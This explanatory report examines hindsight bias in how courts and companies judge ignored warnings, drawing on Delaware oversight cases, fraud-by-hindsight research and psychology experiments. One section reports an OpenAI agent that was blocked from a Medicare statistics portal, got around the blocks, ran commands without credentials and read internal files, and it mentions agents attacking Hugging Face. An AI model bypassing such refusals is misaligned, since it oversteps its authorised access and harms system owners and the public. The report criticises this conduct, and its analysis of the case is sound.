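Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, has its own law on neglected warnings. Its *oversight* cases are usually derivative suits, brought by shareholders on the company's behalf, with any damages going to the company. Under the Court of Chancery's *Caremark* decision (1996), which the Delaware Supreme Court endorsed in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), directors are liable if they made no good-faith effort to set up a reporting system, or if they had one and consciously ignored the information it produced. Either way, the shareholders must show *bad faith*, which here means that the directors knew they were failing in their duties and were not merely careless, even if the losses were large.

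*In re Citigroup* (2009) shows how much protection that gives. The bank had lost billions of dollars on investments tied to subprime mortgages (home loans to borrowers with poor credit), and shareholders said that the directors had ignored obvious red flags. Most of these were public, such as the weakening housing market and the failure of mortgage lenders, so the case was more about the board's failure to act on public information than a subordinate's failure to report a problem. Chancellor William Chandler dismissed the oversight claims. Citigroup had procedures for monitoring risk, and the signs of a worsening market showed at most that the directors had made a bad business decision, not that they had knowingly neglected their duties.

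Chandler warned that a court looking back can hardly ever tell whether directors evaluated a business risk properly. A bank that takes sensible risks will still lose heavily on some of them, and its losses will look the same as a reckless bank's. If judges held directors liable whenever a risk went wrong, directors would avoid risks that shareholders want them to take. He allowed a claim about the departing chief executive's pay package to proceed, and that claim did not require anyone to have foreseen the crash.

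In *In re McDonald's* (2023), shareholders accused an officer, one of the executives who run a company day to day, of ignoring warnings. The officer, David Fairhurst, was McDonald's global head of human resources from 2015 until the company dismissed him in November 2019. The shareholders alleged that he had allowed a culture of sexual harassment to develop and had disregarded signs of it, including restaurant workers' complaints to a federal agency and a strike in several cities in 2018. They also alleged that he had harassed colleagues himself.

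Vice Chancellor Travis Laster held in January 2023 that officers have a duty of oversight, rejecting Fairhurst's argument that only directors do. An officer's duty normally covers the part of the business they run. A head of human resources must make a good-faith effort to learn about harassment, and then deal with red flags or report them upward. An officer may also have to report a sufficiently serious warning about another department. Laster reasoned partly that officers are agents, who have a duty to keep their principal informed. A board meets only occasionally and depends on officers to tell it what happens between meetings.

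Under the new duty, shareholders suing an officer over ignored red flags must still show bad faith, so an officer who overlooks a warning or honestly misjudges its importance is not liable on this ground. Laster found bad faith plausible largely because of Fairhurst's own alleged conduct, since someone who harasses colleagues has a motive for ignoring complaints about harassment. That inference does not depend on how much the scandal later cost McDonald's.

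The scandal did not make everyone who had received warnings liable. In March 2023, Laster dismissed the claims against the directors because they had responded to the problem once they learned of it, even if their response was open to criticism. The claim against Fairhurst later failed too, because the shareholders had not shown that the board was unfit to decide whether the company should sue him. As in the SolarWinds case, no trial established what he had known.

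*Citigroup* and *McDonald's* are more consistent than their results suggest. Citigroup's directors were entitled to take the business risk they faced, whereas the red flags at McDonald's pointed to misconduct that nobody was entitled to tolerate. Requiring bad faith also limits the effect of hindsight. A judge who overestimates how obvious a danger looked may conclude that the defendant should have seen it, but would still have to find that the defendant saw it and ignored it. Some risk of bias remains, because silence can look more deliberate once the harm is known.

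This protection excuses a great deal of carelessness. That may be acceptable when the alternative is to make individuals pay for a company's losses. But a company reviewing its invoice agent mostly wants to find and correct carelessness, and an agent that missed every warning sign in good faith would pass Delaware's test.

### OpenAI's agent and the Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI was testing an AI agent by having it research public spending on medicine. After failing to obtain non-public data from one Australian health agency, the agent tried the website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Australian prime minister Anthony Albanese as saying that blocks on the site were telling the agent "no" and that it found a way around them. The agent got the server to carry out instructions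 without an account or password, read internal files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

The account of what followed comes mostly from nearly 100 pages of government e-mails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament on 23 November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* arranged them into a timeline. Some reports date the breach to 18 June, probably because it was still 18 June in California.

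| Date in Australia, 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach internally |
| 10 September | OpenAI e-mails Services Australia, which runs Medicare |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff notice the e-mail |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability, rate the impact "low" and take the portal offline |
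| 19 September | The responsible minister's team informs the prime minister's office |
| 6 October | OpenAI answers questions at a parliamentary hearing |

The Medicare agent's conduct is easier to judge than the payment in the invoice example. The invoice agent had to estimate how likely fraud was, but the Medicare agent had met an explicit refusal and could have stopped and reported that the figures were not public. Bypassing the block was wrong even if the files behind it were worthless. Australian ministers drew a similar distinction between the conduct and its effect. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", but he and Albanese both described the incident as unacceptable. OpenAI said that its models had taken actions the company "did not intend", which explains the breach but does not excuse the company's controls.

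OpenAI knew about the breach for at least 29 days before it told anyone in Australia, and then wrote to an address meant for cybersecurity tips from the public. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company attributed the gap to "validating and investigating the facts". At the hearing, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company had wanted to understand more before speaking to those affected. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* quotes him as also saying that staff had thought of the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts.

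By 12 August OpenAI had singled out this incident, and it could have warned Services Australia while it verified the details. One e-mail would have let the agency check its own logs and close a hole that other people could have used in the meantime, as it did within five days of receiving the message. Before OpenAI had singled out the incident, there was some reason to check first. It found the breach in a review of billions of agent runs, and passing on every suspicious log entry would probably have swamped the recipients with false alarms.

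SolarWinds had handled a similar choice differently in December 2020. It told investors about the attack on Orion two days after learning of it, and said it was still investigating whether and how far attackers had exploited the vulnerability. The SEC alleged that this wording understated what the company knew, but Judge Engelmayer, taking into account how early the announcement came, thought it gave the full picture.

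Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI "should have informed the impacted parties much sooner", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that he opened with an apology and promised that the company would notify those affected immediately in future. KBC reports that OpenAI had by then told the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours. An apology made under public pressure is weak evidence about what seemed reasonable in August, but the case against the delay rests instead on facts that OpenAI had at the time.

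Politicians and OpenAI itself made these judgments, and a parliamentary hearing does not apply a legal standard of fault. The government set up a taskforce partly to consider whether anyone had committed an offence. The harm was small, so outcome bias should have made people more lenient. The public was probably angry more because the target was Medicare and because OpenAI's agents had attacked the software platform Hugging Face in July.

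Warnings also moved slowly inside the government. Services Australia's staff took about 36 hours to notice the e-mail. After confirming the vulnerability, they planned to brief the minister's office at a regular meeting, and the minister asked for an urgent meeting only after that briefing. The prime minister's office heard nine days after OpenAI's message. Staff spent part of that time checking that the vulnerability was real, the same reason OpenAI gave for its own delay.

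The "low" rating accurately described the damage, but it did not reflect that an AI agent had broken into a government system on its own initiative, which cybersecurity experts called the first hack of its kind. SolarWinds' staff had the same problem with their zero scores. A scale that measures only the harm so far gives near misses low scores, although senior people may learn more about future danger from a near miss than from a familiar fault that does more damage.

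### The warnings that nobody investigated

Kwon agreed at the hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not sent its e-mail. If the company had kept quiet, its silence would probably have looked like a success, and there would be no case to discuss. Most decisions that become cases ended badly. The SEC investigated SolarWinds' scores because of the attack that followed, and Citigroup's shareholders sued because the bank had lost their money.

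Readers cannot work out from case reports how dangerous a warning was. Suppose that 1,000 software companies each receive an odd report like the one SolarWinds received in June, and all of them give it a low score. Nothing happens at 995 companies, but at the other five the report is the first sign of a serious attack. Only those five cases reach the courts. A lawyer who reads all five judgments will find an ignored report before every attack and may conclude that ignoring such reports is reckless. The actual risk was 0.5%, which the lawyer could not learn from the judgments. Whether that risk is high enough to justify telling the chief executive depends on the size of the possible loss and how disruptive it would be to interrupt her.

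Decisions to escalate are also missing from case reports. There is usually no lawsuit when an employee reports a warning and the company stops the attack, and a false alarm wastes an executive's time but doesn't reach a court. The reports therefore contain many examples of people who should have spoken up and hardly any of people who did so needlessly. A company that trained an AI agent on them would probably get one that escalates too often.

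Harm also influences which facts about a case are recorded. The complaint against SolarWinds quotes a few chat messages from a year in which its staff must have written many thousands. Lawyers found those messages by working backwards from the attack. Defendants can supply some of the missing context, but on the points discussed here, *SolarWinds*, *Citigroup* and *McDonald's* all ended without a trial where they could do so fully.

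No victim complained about the Medicare breach, and OpenAI found it by searching its own records. Companies rarely have such a complete record of what their human employees considered and did. But OpenAI began the search because of the attack on Hugging Face, so an earlier harm still determined when anyone looked. OpenAI was also looking for misconduct, and would have had no reason to note when an agent was refused and stopped.

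Searching is also expensive. Information Age reports that OpenAI was spending more than US$500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data on some 7,000 dedicated processors. Anthropic, another AI developer, told the same hearing that it had found no similar cases involving Australian government systems. KBC reports that Anthropic had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts. Finding no cases in a search that large gives some evidence of how often agents misbehave, which no collection of lawsuits can provide. To learn how often agents are right to continue without asking, a company would also have to review a sample of decisions that ended well.

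## How courts guard against hindsight, and what studies of their opinions found

Several rules of American law limit how a court may use its knowledge of a bad result. Some exclude evidence. For example, if a factory owner adds a guard to a machine after an accident, the injured worker generally cannot use the new guard to show that the owner had been careless. Other rules change the question the judge or jury must answer, or end the case before trial.

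### What the rules take out of a case

Gulati, Rachlinski and Langevoort (2004) write in *Fraud by Hindsight* that a doctor is liable for malpractice only for failing to provide customary care. Jurors therefore compare the treatment with what other doctors do, rather than deciding for themselves what would have been sensible. This standard is less prone to hindsight bias because the custom existed before the patient got worse, although jurors usually learn about it from expert witnesses who know the outcome.

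Company directors have stronger protection. Under the *business judgment rule*, a court will not ask whether a decision was wise if the directors made it in good faith, had no personal interest in it and informed themselves adequately. Gulati and colleagues attribute the rule to the difficulty of judging in hindsight, which Chancellor Chandler also described in *Citigroup*. Courts therefore refuse to hold managers liable even for decisions that look negligent. In malpractice cases, by contrast, a jury still decides whether the doctor fell short. Hal Arkes and Cindy Schipani compared the two areas of law in *Medical Malpractice v. the Business Judgment Rule* (1994), an article on hindsight bias.

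In the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, Congress created a *safe harbour* for forward-looking statements, such as a prediction of next year's revenue. Investors generally cannot win damages over such a statement if the company identified it as a forecast and attached meaningful warnings about what could make it wrong. Hoffman (2006), in *The "Duty" to Be a Rational Shareholder*, classes the safe harbour as an immunity rather than a ruling that the forecast was immaterial. The trier of fact no longer decides whether a protected forecast was reasonable. But someone must still decide whether the warnings were meaningful, and a warning about exactly what went wrong looks more meaningful in hindsight.

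### From one bank's loans to a general rule

Judges also made their own rule for securities cases. The plaintiffs in *Denny v. Barber* (1978) accused a bank of lending unsoundly, setting aside too little for bad loans, writing them off late and making speculative investments. The bank had issued optimistic reports in 1973 and early 1974, and described the problems only in late 1974. Judge Henry Friendly of the Second Circuit upheld the dismissal of the complaint, which he called "an example of alleging fraud by hindsight". The plaintiffs claimed that the bank should have made its later disclosures earlier, but they did not identify particular transactions whose dangers the bank had recognized, or recklessly missed, when it issued the optimistic reports. Friendly added that the bank could not have foreseen the later surge in oil prices or New York City's financial crisis any better than the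 public.

In *DiLeo v. Ernst & Young* (1990), Judge Frank Easterbrook of the Seventh Circuit brought Friendly's remark closer to a general rule. A bank's shareholders had sued its accountants over loans that the bank could not collect. Easterbrook wrote that only a fraction of financial declines reflect fraud, so plaintiffs could not rely only on the contrast between an optimistic statement and a later pessimistic one. They had to offer facts that would distinguish fraud from what was clear only in hindsight. "There is no 'fraud by hindsight'," he wrote, and many other judges repeated the phrase.

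A dismissal on this ground keeps the whole case from reaching a jury. It also comes before *discovery*, when the company would have to hand over its internal documents, so the plaintiffs must show what the managers knew without having seen those documents.

### Correcting a bias or clearing the docket

Gulati and fellow law professors searched a legal database for opinions in securities cases that used the phrase "fraud by hindsight". They found 21 from 1978 to 1990 and 320 from 1991 to 2002. The 320 made up 29% of the 1,097 opinions in securities class actions (suits on behalf of many investors) in those twelve years. The number of such lawsuits roughly tripled after *DiLeo*, but annual use of the phrase rose thirteenfold.

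The researchers considered two explanations. Judges might have recognized hindsight bias and found a way to correct for it. Or they might have wanted to dispose of weak, time-consuming lawsuits early, something the ordinary rules of procedure discourage, and used hindsight bias as a respectable reason for doing so. The researchers worked out how the opinions would differ under the two explanations, then read the opinions.

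| | If judges are correcting a bias | If judges are managing caseloads | What the opinions showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage of the case | Summary judgment or trial | Before discovery | 299 of 320 before discovery |
| Issue | Materiality of early warnings | Intent | Intent in over 98% |
| Remedy | Comparison with standards set beforehand | A caution about hindsight | Mostly cautions |
| Hindsight that favours companies | Courts guard against it too | Courts let it stand | Courts let it stand |
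| Change over time | More accurate | Broader | Broader, with little refinement |

A rule that corrects for hindsight should appear late in a case, when the judge knows more. At the outset the judge has little except the complaint, so a failed forecast is at least some sign that managers were hiding something. By summary judgment the judge has seen much of what the managers saw, so the failure adds little information and mostly distorts the judge's view. But between 1997 and 2002, only 3% of securities opinions with the phrase came at summary judgment, compared with 12% of those without it.

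The more serious problem is the remedy, because experiments have found that telling people about hindsight bias does not remove it. A judge who only warns against the bias is still exposed to it. Gulati and colleagues thought that courts could have looked for outside standards, such as accounting rules or expert evidence on when stock analysts start to take merger talks seriously. Most judges instead asked whether the complaint contained evidence from the time of the alleged fraud, and used their own judgment to assess it.

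That requirement helps less than it seems to. Suppose a software company promises a voice-recognition product in six months and fails to deliver. An engineer's worried memo from the first week is evidence from the time, but it may have been one of twenty memos, most of them cheerful. Now that everyone knows voice recognition is harder than it looked, the memo seems like proof that the managers knew, and the plaintiffs' lawyers will pick it out, as the SEC picked out chat messages in the SolarWinds case.

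Hindsight can also help a company. Under the *bespeaks caution* doctrine, warnings in one part of a document can cancel out optimistic claims in another. Hoffman describes a suit by investors in the fashion company Donna Karan, whose prospectus presented rising perfume sales as a success while the beauty division was losing money. The prospectus also said that the division had never made a profit, and the court held the optimistic statement immaterial. That warning was plain enough to notice at the time, but a vaguer one, listed among dozens of standard risks, will also stand out once the risk has materialized. A judge may then overestimate how much attention a reasonable investor would have paid to it. Gulati and colleagues found that courts applied the doctrine enthusiastically and with little concern about hindsight, sometimes in the same opinion that condemned fraud by hindsight.

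They read 125 of the opinions closely to see what the phrase contributed to judges' reasoning. In 100, the judge appeared to have fully considered the bad outcome, and in most of those found that it did not adequately support a claim of fraud. In 21 others, the phrase had no apparent connection to the outcome. Only four judges rejected outcome evidence as unreliable.

Yet defendants won 70% of the time in opinions that used the phrase and 47% of the time in those that did not. This gap does not show that using the phrase helped defendants win, because a judge who has already decided that a complaint is weak may add it as a flourish. Gulati and colleagues suspect that this is what usually happened. An opinion records the reasons a judge chose to give, which may not be the reasons the judge reached the decision.

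They found some support for this reading in the Ninth Circuit, which covers California. Until 1995 that court refused to adopt the Second Circuit's stricter standard, which required complaints to state facts supporting a "strong inference" of intent. From 1991 to 1994 the Ninth Circuit had about 35% of the securities class action filings in their sample, but only 5 of the 83 opinions (6%) that used the phrase. Congress then imposed the strict standard on every circuit, and from 1996 to 2002 the Ninth Circuit's share of these opinions rose to 16%. That was still about half its usual share of filings, so the statute doesn't fully explain the difference. But the timing suggests that judges used the phrase mainly as shorthand for a complaint without enough facts.

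Gulati and colleagues concluded that the rule had become a way to screen cases early, and they softened their original account of judges' motives. Judges treated complaints that relied on a bad outcome as presumptively weak, but found ways around the rule when the facts looked suspicious enough, rather than simply throwing out a type of lawsuit they disliked. Gulati and colleagues still found it paradoxical that judges warned that hindsight makes human judgment unreliable, then relied on their own judgment to tell real fraud from hindsight.

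### Importance and intent

To prove fraud, plaintiffs must show *scienter*, a guilty state of mind, as well as materiality. Managers have scienter if they knew that a statement was misleading or, according to nearly all lower courts, were reckless about whether it was. Hindsight affects materiality more directly than scienter. As with bad faith in the Delaware cases, to find scienter a judge who thinks a failure was predictable must also infer that the managers actually predicted it or recklessly ignored it.

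A court trying to correct the bias would therefore worry most about it when judging materiality. Gulati and colleagues first sorted the opinions by the section in which the phrase appeared, and classed about 60% as concerning intent and 35% as concerning materiality. After reading the passages more closely, they reclassified almost all the materiality opinions as concerning intent, which raised that share to more than 98%. They thought intent was also the more useful ground for disposing of a case when a judge has too many. Plaintiffs usually complain of several omissions, and a judge must find all of them immaterial to dispose of the case, whereas a finding of no intent ends the case against a defendant at once.

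The 98% depends on how the researchers interpreted each passage, and they knew which hypothesis it would support. If the figure is right, at most about six opinions nationwide over twelve years applied the rule to materiality. Hoffman, who went by what judges said they were deciding, found 15 opinions in the Second Circuit alone that gave fraud by hindsight as a reason for holding something immaterial. His sample covered a longer period and more kinds of lawsuit, but much of the difference probably comes from the method, and he accepted that the other team's closer reading was likely to be more accurate. His 15 opinions are 4% of the 385 he studied. By either count, courts rarely invoked the rule on materiality, the issue that hindsight distorts most directly.

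Materiality and intent also overlap more than the counts suggest. When they file a complaint, plaintiffs seldom have direct evidence of what managers were thinking, so courts often ask whether the missing information was so obviously important that withholding it was reckless. As Gulati and colleagues acknowledge, this is a stricter version of the materiality question. Some judges who wrote about intent may therefore have been guarding against overestimating a fact's importance.

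Precedent may be another reason judges developed so little protection against hindsight on materiality. Some trial courts had held that a company's results for a quarter could not be material until the quarter was over, a fixed rule that left little room for hindsight. The First Circuit rejected this rule in *Shaw v. Digital Equipment* (1996) because it conflicted with the Supreme Court's flexible test in *Basic*. The law professor Theresa Gabaldon suggested this explanation to Gulati and colleagues, who found some support for it but noted that it cannot explain the lack of safeguards against hindsight on intent.

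Donelson and Prentice (2012), in *Scienter Pleading and Rule 10b-5*, analysed fraud claims against companies' outside auditors and found few facts that courts consistently treated as signs of intent or of its absence. They argue that such vague law leaves judges almost free to reach whatever result they think right, which makes unconscious bias worse. Inconsistent rulings do not by themselves show that hindsight was the cause, however, and auditors are an unusual kind of defendant. Earlier research they cite also found that the federal circuits' different pleading standards changed how often judges dismissed cases, so the wording of the law does have some effect.

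### Facts that judges call immaterial without a jury

*TSC* left materiality mostly to the trier of fact, and many lawyers believed that judges seldom decided it themselves. Hoffman tested this belief on opinions from the Second Circuit and its trial courts, issued from 1976 to November 2004, that cited *TSC* or *Basic* and discussed the reasonable investor. He found 472 opinions, of which 385 made an identifiable ruling on materiality. In 44% of those 385, the court held at least one claim immaterial as a matter of law. Hoffman had treated any rate under 10% as confirming that such rulings were rare.

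Not all these rulings ended the lawsuit. Courts found at least one statement or omission immaterial in 53% of the opinions where plaintiffs complained of three or more, compared with 39% where they complained of only one. The real rate across all decisions may also be lower than 44%, because a judge who refuses to dismiss a claim is less likely to write an opinion. But the lawyers' belief would be right only if 44% were several times the real rate.

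The rate was 48% in opinions on motions to dismiss and 36% at summary judgment, a difference that could be due to chance. Hoffman also found no reliable change over the three decades. He took this as evidence against the theory that judges used immateriality to reduce their caseloads, since he would have expected them to do so more as early rulings became more accepted. This is some reason for caution in extending the conclusions of Gulati and colleagues from intent to materiality. But plaintiffs may have brought stronger cases in later years, and the rate could then have stayed steady even if judges became stricter.

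The most common reason for these rulings, given in 58 opinions, was that the information was trivial. In *Nelson v. Paramount Communications* (1994), two companies had agreed in principle on a ratio for exchanging shares before their merger talks broke down. They were only in contact when one of them issued a document that did not mention the talks. The talks later resumed and the merger went through. The judge held that this contact was not material, although a reader who knew about the merger could easily have seen the breakdown as a pause in a single negotiation.

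In a 2003 case, the energy company Duke had inflated its revenue by $217 million through trades that cancelled each other out. The court found the sum immaterial because it was only 0.3% of revenue, even though the share price had fallen when the allegations became public. Neither judge simply worked backwards from what happened later, but both rulings may still have been wrong. Hoffman mainly complains that judges expect investors to be more rational than they are, and a judge can make that mistake even while resisting hindsight.

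### The case for screening early

A rule may be worth having even if it does not eliminate the bias that judges cite to justify it. Judges and many academics have complained that lawyers file securities suits after any large fall in a share price, hoping for a settlement. Discovery is expensive, so a company may pay to end a case it would win. Gulati and colleagues quote a securities casebook's claim that a class action that survives the early motions "will almost certainly be settled". They also cite evidence that investors welcome the screening of such suits.

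Settlement also weakens Gulati and colleagues' argument about timing. They would expect a safeguard against hindsight at summary judgment or trial, when the bias does the most harm. But if companies settle partly because they fear how a jury will judge them after the event, hindsight affects the settlement price long before trial. Dismissal may then be the only protection early enough to help. Gulati and colleagues can reasonably answer that judges used the phrase at the early stage even more than they used other grounds. Opinions cannot resolve the disagreement, because they leave out the settlements and the fears behind them.

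Judges can also be right to consider how things turned out. A company that announces today that its chief executive is leaving after disputes with the board almost certainly knew about the disputes five minutes ago, and probably a month ago. The outcome is good evidence of what the company was hiding, and a judge who ignored it would be less accurate. It is weaker evidence if a year has passed, or if something like the oil shock in *Denny* has happened in between. Friendly's opinion allowed judges to make this distinction, but Easterbrook's slogan does not if judges take it literally.

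Some judges have taken it literally. In *Zucker v. Quasha* (1995), the mail-order company Hanover Direct sold securities to the public when 95% of a quarter had passed, without disclosing how the quarter was going. It announced disappointing results soon afterwards, but the judge refused to infer that it had known about them when it sold the securities. In *Shaw*, where a large quarterly loss also followed soon after a public offering, the First Circuit allowed the inference because the gap was so short. Gulati and colleagues think the *Zucker* plaintiffs had shown enough to reach discovery, though they found only a handful of such cases.

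Nobody can tell from the opinions how often early dismissals are mistaken in this way. The best evidence would be in the companies' own files, which plaintiffs never see if the case is dismissed before discovery. Most cases that survive dismissal settle, usually without any finding about what the managers knew.

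## Experiments on jurors and judges who know the outcome

An experiment can come close to showing how a judge would have ruled without knowing what happened next, which a court opinion cannot do. Researchers give the same file to two groups of people, tell only one group how things turned out, and compare the answers. If they assign people to the groups at random, a large difference probably comes from knowing the outcome.

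### A war in Nepal with four endings

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 article, describes the experiments that began this research. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff asked students at two Israeli universities to read passages of about 150 words on unfamiliar events. One passage described the campaign that the British in India began against the Gurkas of Nepal in 1814. The Gurkas had only about 12,000 men, but they fought bravely on ground that suited them, and the British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses".

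The students assigned probabilities totaling 100% to four possible outcomes. Some had read only the passage, while others had also read a final sentence stating which outcome had occurred. Fischhoff gave each of four groups a different ending, so three groups read a false one.

| Outcome | Average estimate without an ending | Average estimate after reading that this outcome occurred |
|---|---|---|
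| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurka victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff ran this design six times, using four events, which gave 24 comparisons of this kind. The reported outcome looked more likely in all 24, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Reading that something had happened roughly doubled the odds students gave it, and the effect was strongest for outcomes that had looked least likely. Only 2% of the students who read an ending called it certain. Most still thought things could have gone differently, so they could easily have believed they were being fair.

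The students also rated, on a seven-point scale, how relevant each fact had been to the outcome. In one group of Hebrew-speaking students, the fact that the officers learned caution late scored 4.3 when no ending was given, 5.8 after a British victory and 4.1 after a Gurka victory. The sentence calling the start of the campaign "not glorious" scored 4.5, 4.6 and 5.9 respectively. Knowing the ending changed which facts seemed relevant but did not make the facts seem more relevant overall.

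Some of that change is reasonable, because a fact that helps to explain a British victory may not help to explain a Gurka one. Fischhoff therefore gave the materials to 80 other students and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing the ending. Being told an ending still raised the probability they gave it by 9.2 points on average, and their relevance ratings still varied with the ending. Another 94 students guessed how students elsewhere had answered without knowing the ending. Those who had been told an ending put its probability 8.7 points higher than those who had not. Neither increase was reliably smaller than the original 10.8 points.

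Of these tasks, guessing other people's answers is the most like a juror's, because a juror must work out what a company's managers could have seen. A reader may learn something about colonial wars from how one ended, but that lesson could not have affected the answers of students who never saw the ending.

People also misremember their own forecasts. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the students tried to recall their answers. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events that had not.

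### How large and how reliable the effect is

Two meta-analyses found that hindsight bias is modest on average. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17, which they called small. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 95 studies and found a difference of 0.39 standard deviations between judgments made with and without knowledge of the outcome. If the answers follow a bell curve, the average person who knows the outcome gives a higher estimate than about 65% of those who do not. With groups of equal size, a correlation of 0.17 corresponds to a difference of about 0.35 standard deviations, so the two results are similar.

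The averages may overstate the effect in court. Guilbault and colleagues found larger effects for general-knowledge questions, such as the distance between two cities, than for real events and case histories. They also found larger effects for neutral outcomes than for good or bad ones. A lawsuit usually presents a case history with a bad outcome.

Recent attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have produced conflicting results. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, closely repeated the experiment in which students tried to ignore the ending. With 890 participants, they found an average difference of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated the same experiment with 431 people in Brazil, after registering their plan, and found no significant difference. When they pooled all their comparisons, the difference was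 0.12. Their 95% interval, 0.07 to 0.37, is so lopsided around 0.12 that it may contain a misprint.

FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists these two results and another failure from 2024. But it describes that failure in almost the same words as the Brazilian one, so the two may be the same study.

Rubin, who writes about research methods, quotes a 2026 article in which Hartmut Blank and colleagues conclude that researchers have overestimated how general hindsight bias is. They tested whether scientists who register their plans in advance are less prone to it, and found no support for the idea. One Brazilian study does not outweigh the meta-analyses, but it is a good reason not to apply Fischhoff's figures directly to a courtroom. Experiments that resemble a trial are more useful for estimating the bias there.

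### A drawbridge in Duluth

In American negligence cases, the law often treats a precaution as an economic question. Under a formula by Judge Learned Hand, a defendant was careless not to take a precaution if its cost, *B*, was less than the probability of the injury, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*:

*B* < *P* × *L*

In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) built an experiment around this formula with 76 Stanford students. The students listened to a 30-minute recording with slides about a new drawbridge in Duluth. The city could pay an operator $100,000 a year to watch the river in winter and raise the bridge if debris threatened to block the water. A flood would cost $1 million, so the operator was worth hiring if the chance of a preventable flood was more than 10% a year.

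One group heard the evidence as a planning hearing, before any flood, and decided whether the city should hire the operator. The other two groups heard it as a trial in which the city had not hired anyone, a loose barge and ice had jammed under the bridge, and the river had flooded a bakery. They had to hold the city liable if the probability of a flood, given what the city knew when it decided, had been above 10%.

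One of the trial groups also received a warning. At the start, the judge told them to consider how events could have turned out differently. The city's lawyer asked them to imagine there had been no flood. Before they decided, the judge reminded them that "hindsight vision is always 20/20" and asked them to think of other ways things might have gone.

| Group | Number of students | Share who favoured the operator or held the city liable |
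|---|---|---|
| Planning hearing | 25 | 24% |
| Trial | 26 | 57.7% |
| Trial with the warning | 25 | 56.0% |

Three-quarters of the planning group thought the city could reasonably do without the operator, but most of the students in the trial groups called the same choice negligent. The trial groups also estimated a higher probability of a flood.

The groups disagreed, but the experiment doesn't establish which was right. Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge that people may underestimate a danger that has not yet materialized. The evidence at the hearing gives some support to the planning group. The river had reached dangerous levels in only five of 60 years, or about 8%, and had never risen as high as the new bridge. A flood like the one in the trial also required something to jam under the bridge.

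With so few students, the size of the effect is uncertain. The gap between the planning group and the two trial groups together was 33 points, but by the usual calculation the true gap could be from about 11 to 55 points. The effect of the warning is even less certain. It made a difference of less than 2 points, but an experiment this small could easily have missed a real 20-point reduction in findings of liability.

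Other research provides stronger evidence that warnings do not reduce hindsight bias. Guilbault and colleagues found that the bias was no smaller in studies that included an attempt to reduce it. Fischhoff's own review, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), concludes that warning people has "no discernible effect".

Students at the trial knew about the flood, but they were also judging blame, which students at the planning hearing were not. People may set a stricter standard when they are deciding whether somebody should pay. Kamin and Rachlinski reply that all the students had to base their decision on the probability, and that the probability estimates were higher at the trial. But among students who held the city liable, the average estimate was 17.8%, close to the 15.9% among those who had chosen to hire the operator. Some students may have decided first whether the city was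 to blame and then picked a figure above or below 10% to match.

The students also decided individually, so the experiment did not test what happens when jurors discuss a case. Individual judgments still matter in practice, because most lawsuits settle, and the lawyers and clients who negotiate the settlements also know the outcome.

### What remains after someone sets the outcome aside

Warnings probably fail because people use the outcome to reinterpret the other facts. *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) reviews research on how this happens. A manager who reviews the payment to new bank details, already knowing that a thief took the money, can illustrate their account.

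When the manager learns about the theft, she connects it with what she already knows about the payment. Facts that fit the theft come to mind more easily, and she tends to overlook facts that don't. The unfamiliar account now seems important, while the delivered goods and the correct amount seem irrelevant. Roese and Vohs describe a study by Therese Louie in which people who learned that a company's shares had risen or fallen had thoughts about the company that mostly matched the movement. Memory can change in the same way. Linda Carli had people read about a romantic encounter and told only some of them that it had ended in rape. A week later, those who knew the ending misremembered details in ways that fitted it.

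The manager then forms a causal story. Before the payment, an e-mail about a change of bank could have had several causes and led to several results. Afterwards, she has only one result and a simple explanation for it: a thief broke into the supplier's mailbox, wrote the e-mail and waited for the money. Robyn Dawes argued that people can appreciate the many possible causes and effects when they look ahead, but neglect the role of chance when they look back because they attend to a single outcome. A better story makes the bias stronger. A surprising outcome can also increase it, but only if people find an explanation that removes the surprise.

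The story is now easy to follow, and the manager may mistake that ease for a sign that the theft was likely. If a colleague tells her to disregard the theft, she can leave it out of her argument. But she still has the new ranking of the facts and the story that connects them, and she may not realize that either came from knowing the outcome.

Gulati and colleagues describe the same effect in a hypothetical example about a late voice-recognition product. People infer from the missed deadline that the technology was difficult. Even when they try to ignore the missed deadline, they still believe this and assume that the managers knew it too.

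Fischhoff's relevance ratings support this account. He compared students who were free to use the ending with students who tried to ignore it, using the ratings of students who had read no ending as a baseline. For 128 of 184 ratings (70%), both groups' averages moved in the same direction from the baseline, compared with about half expected by chance. So the students who tried to ignore the ending still kept much of the altered view of the facts, as well as the higher probability.

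Fischhoff also considered other explanations for the higher estimates. People might start from 100%, since the event happened, and adjust downwards too little. Or they might reason backwards from the outcome, as someone who solves a maze from the exit may never notice the wrong turnings. But Fischhoff thought that reinterpretation best explained why people do not notice the effect, because people make sense of new information so naturally.

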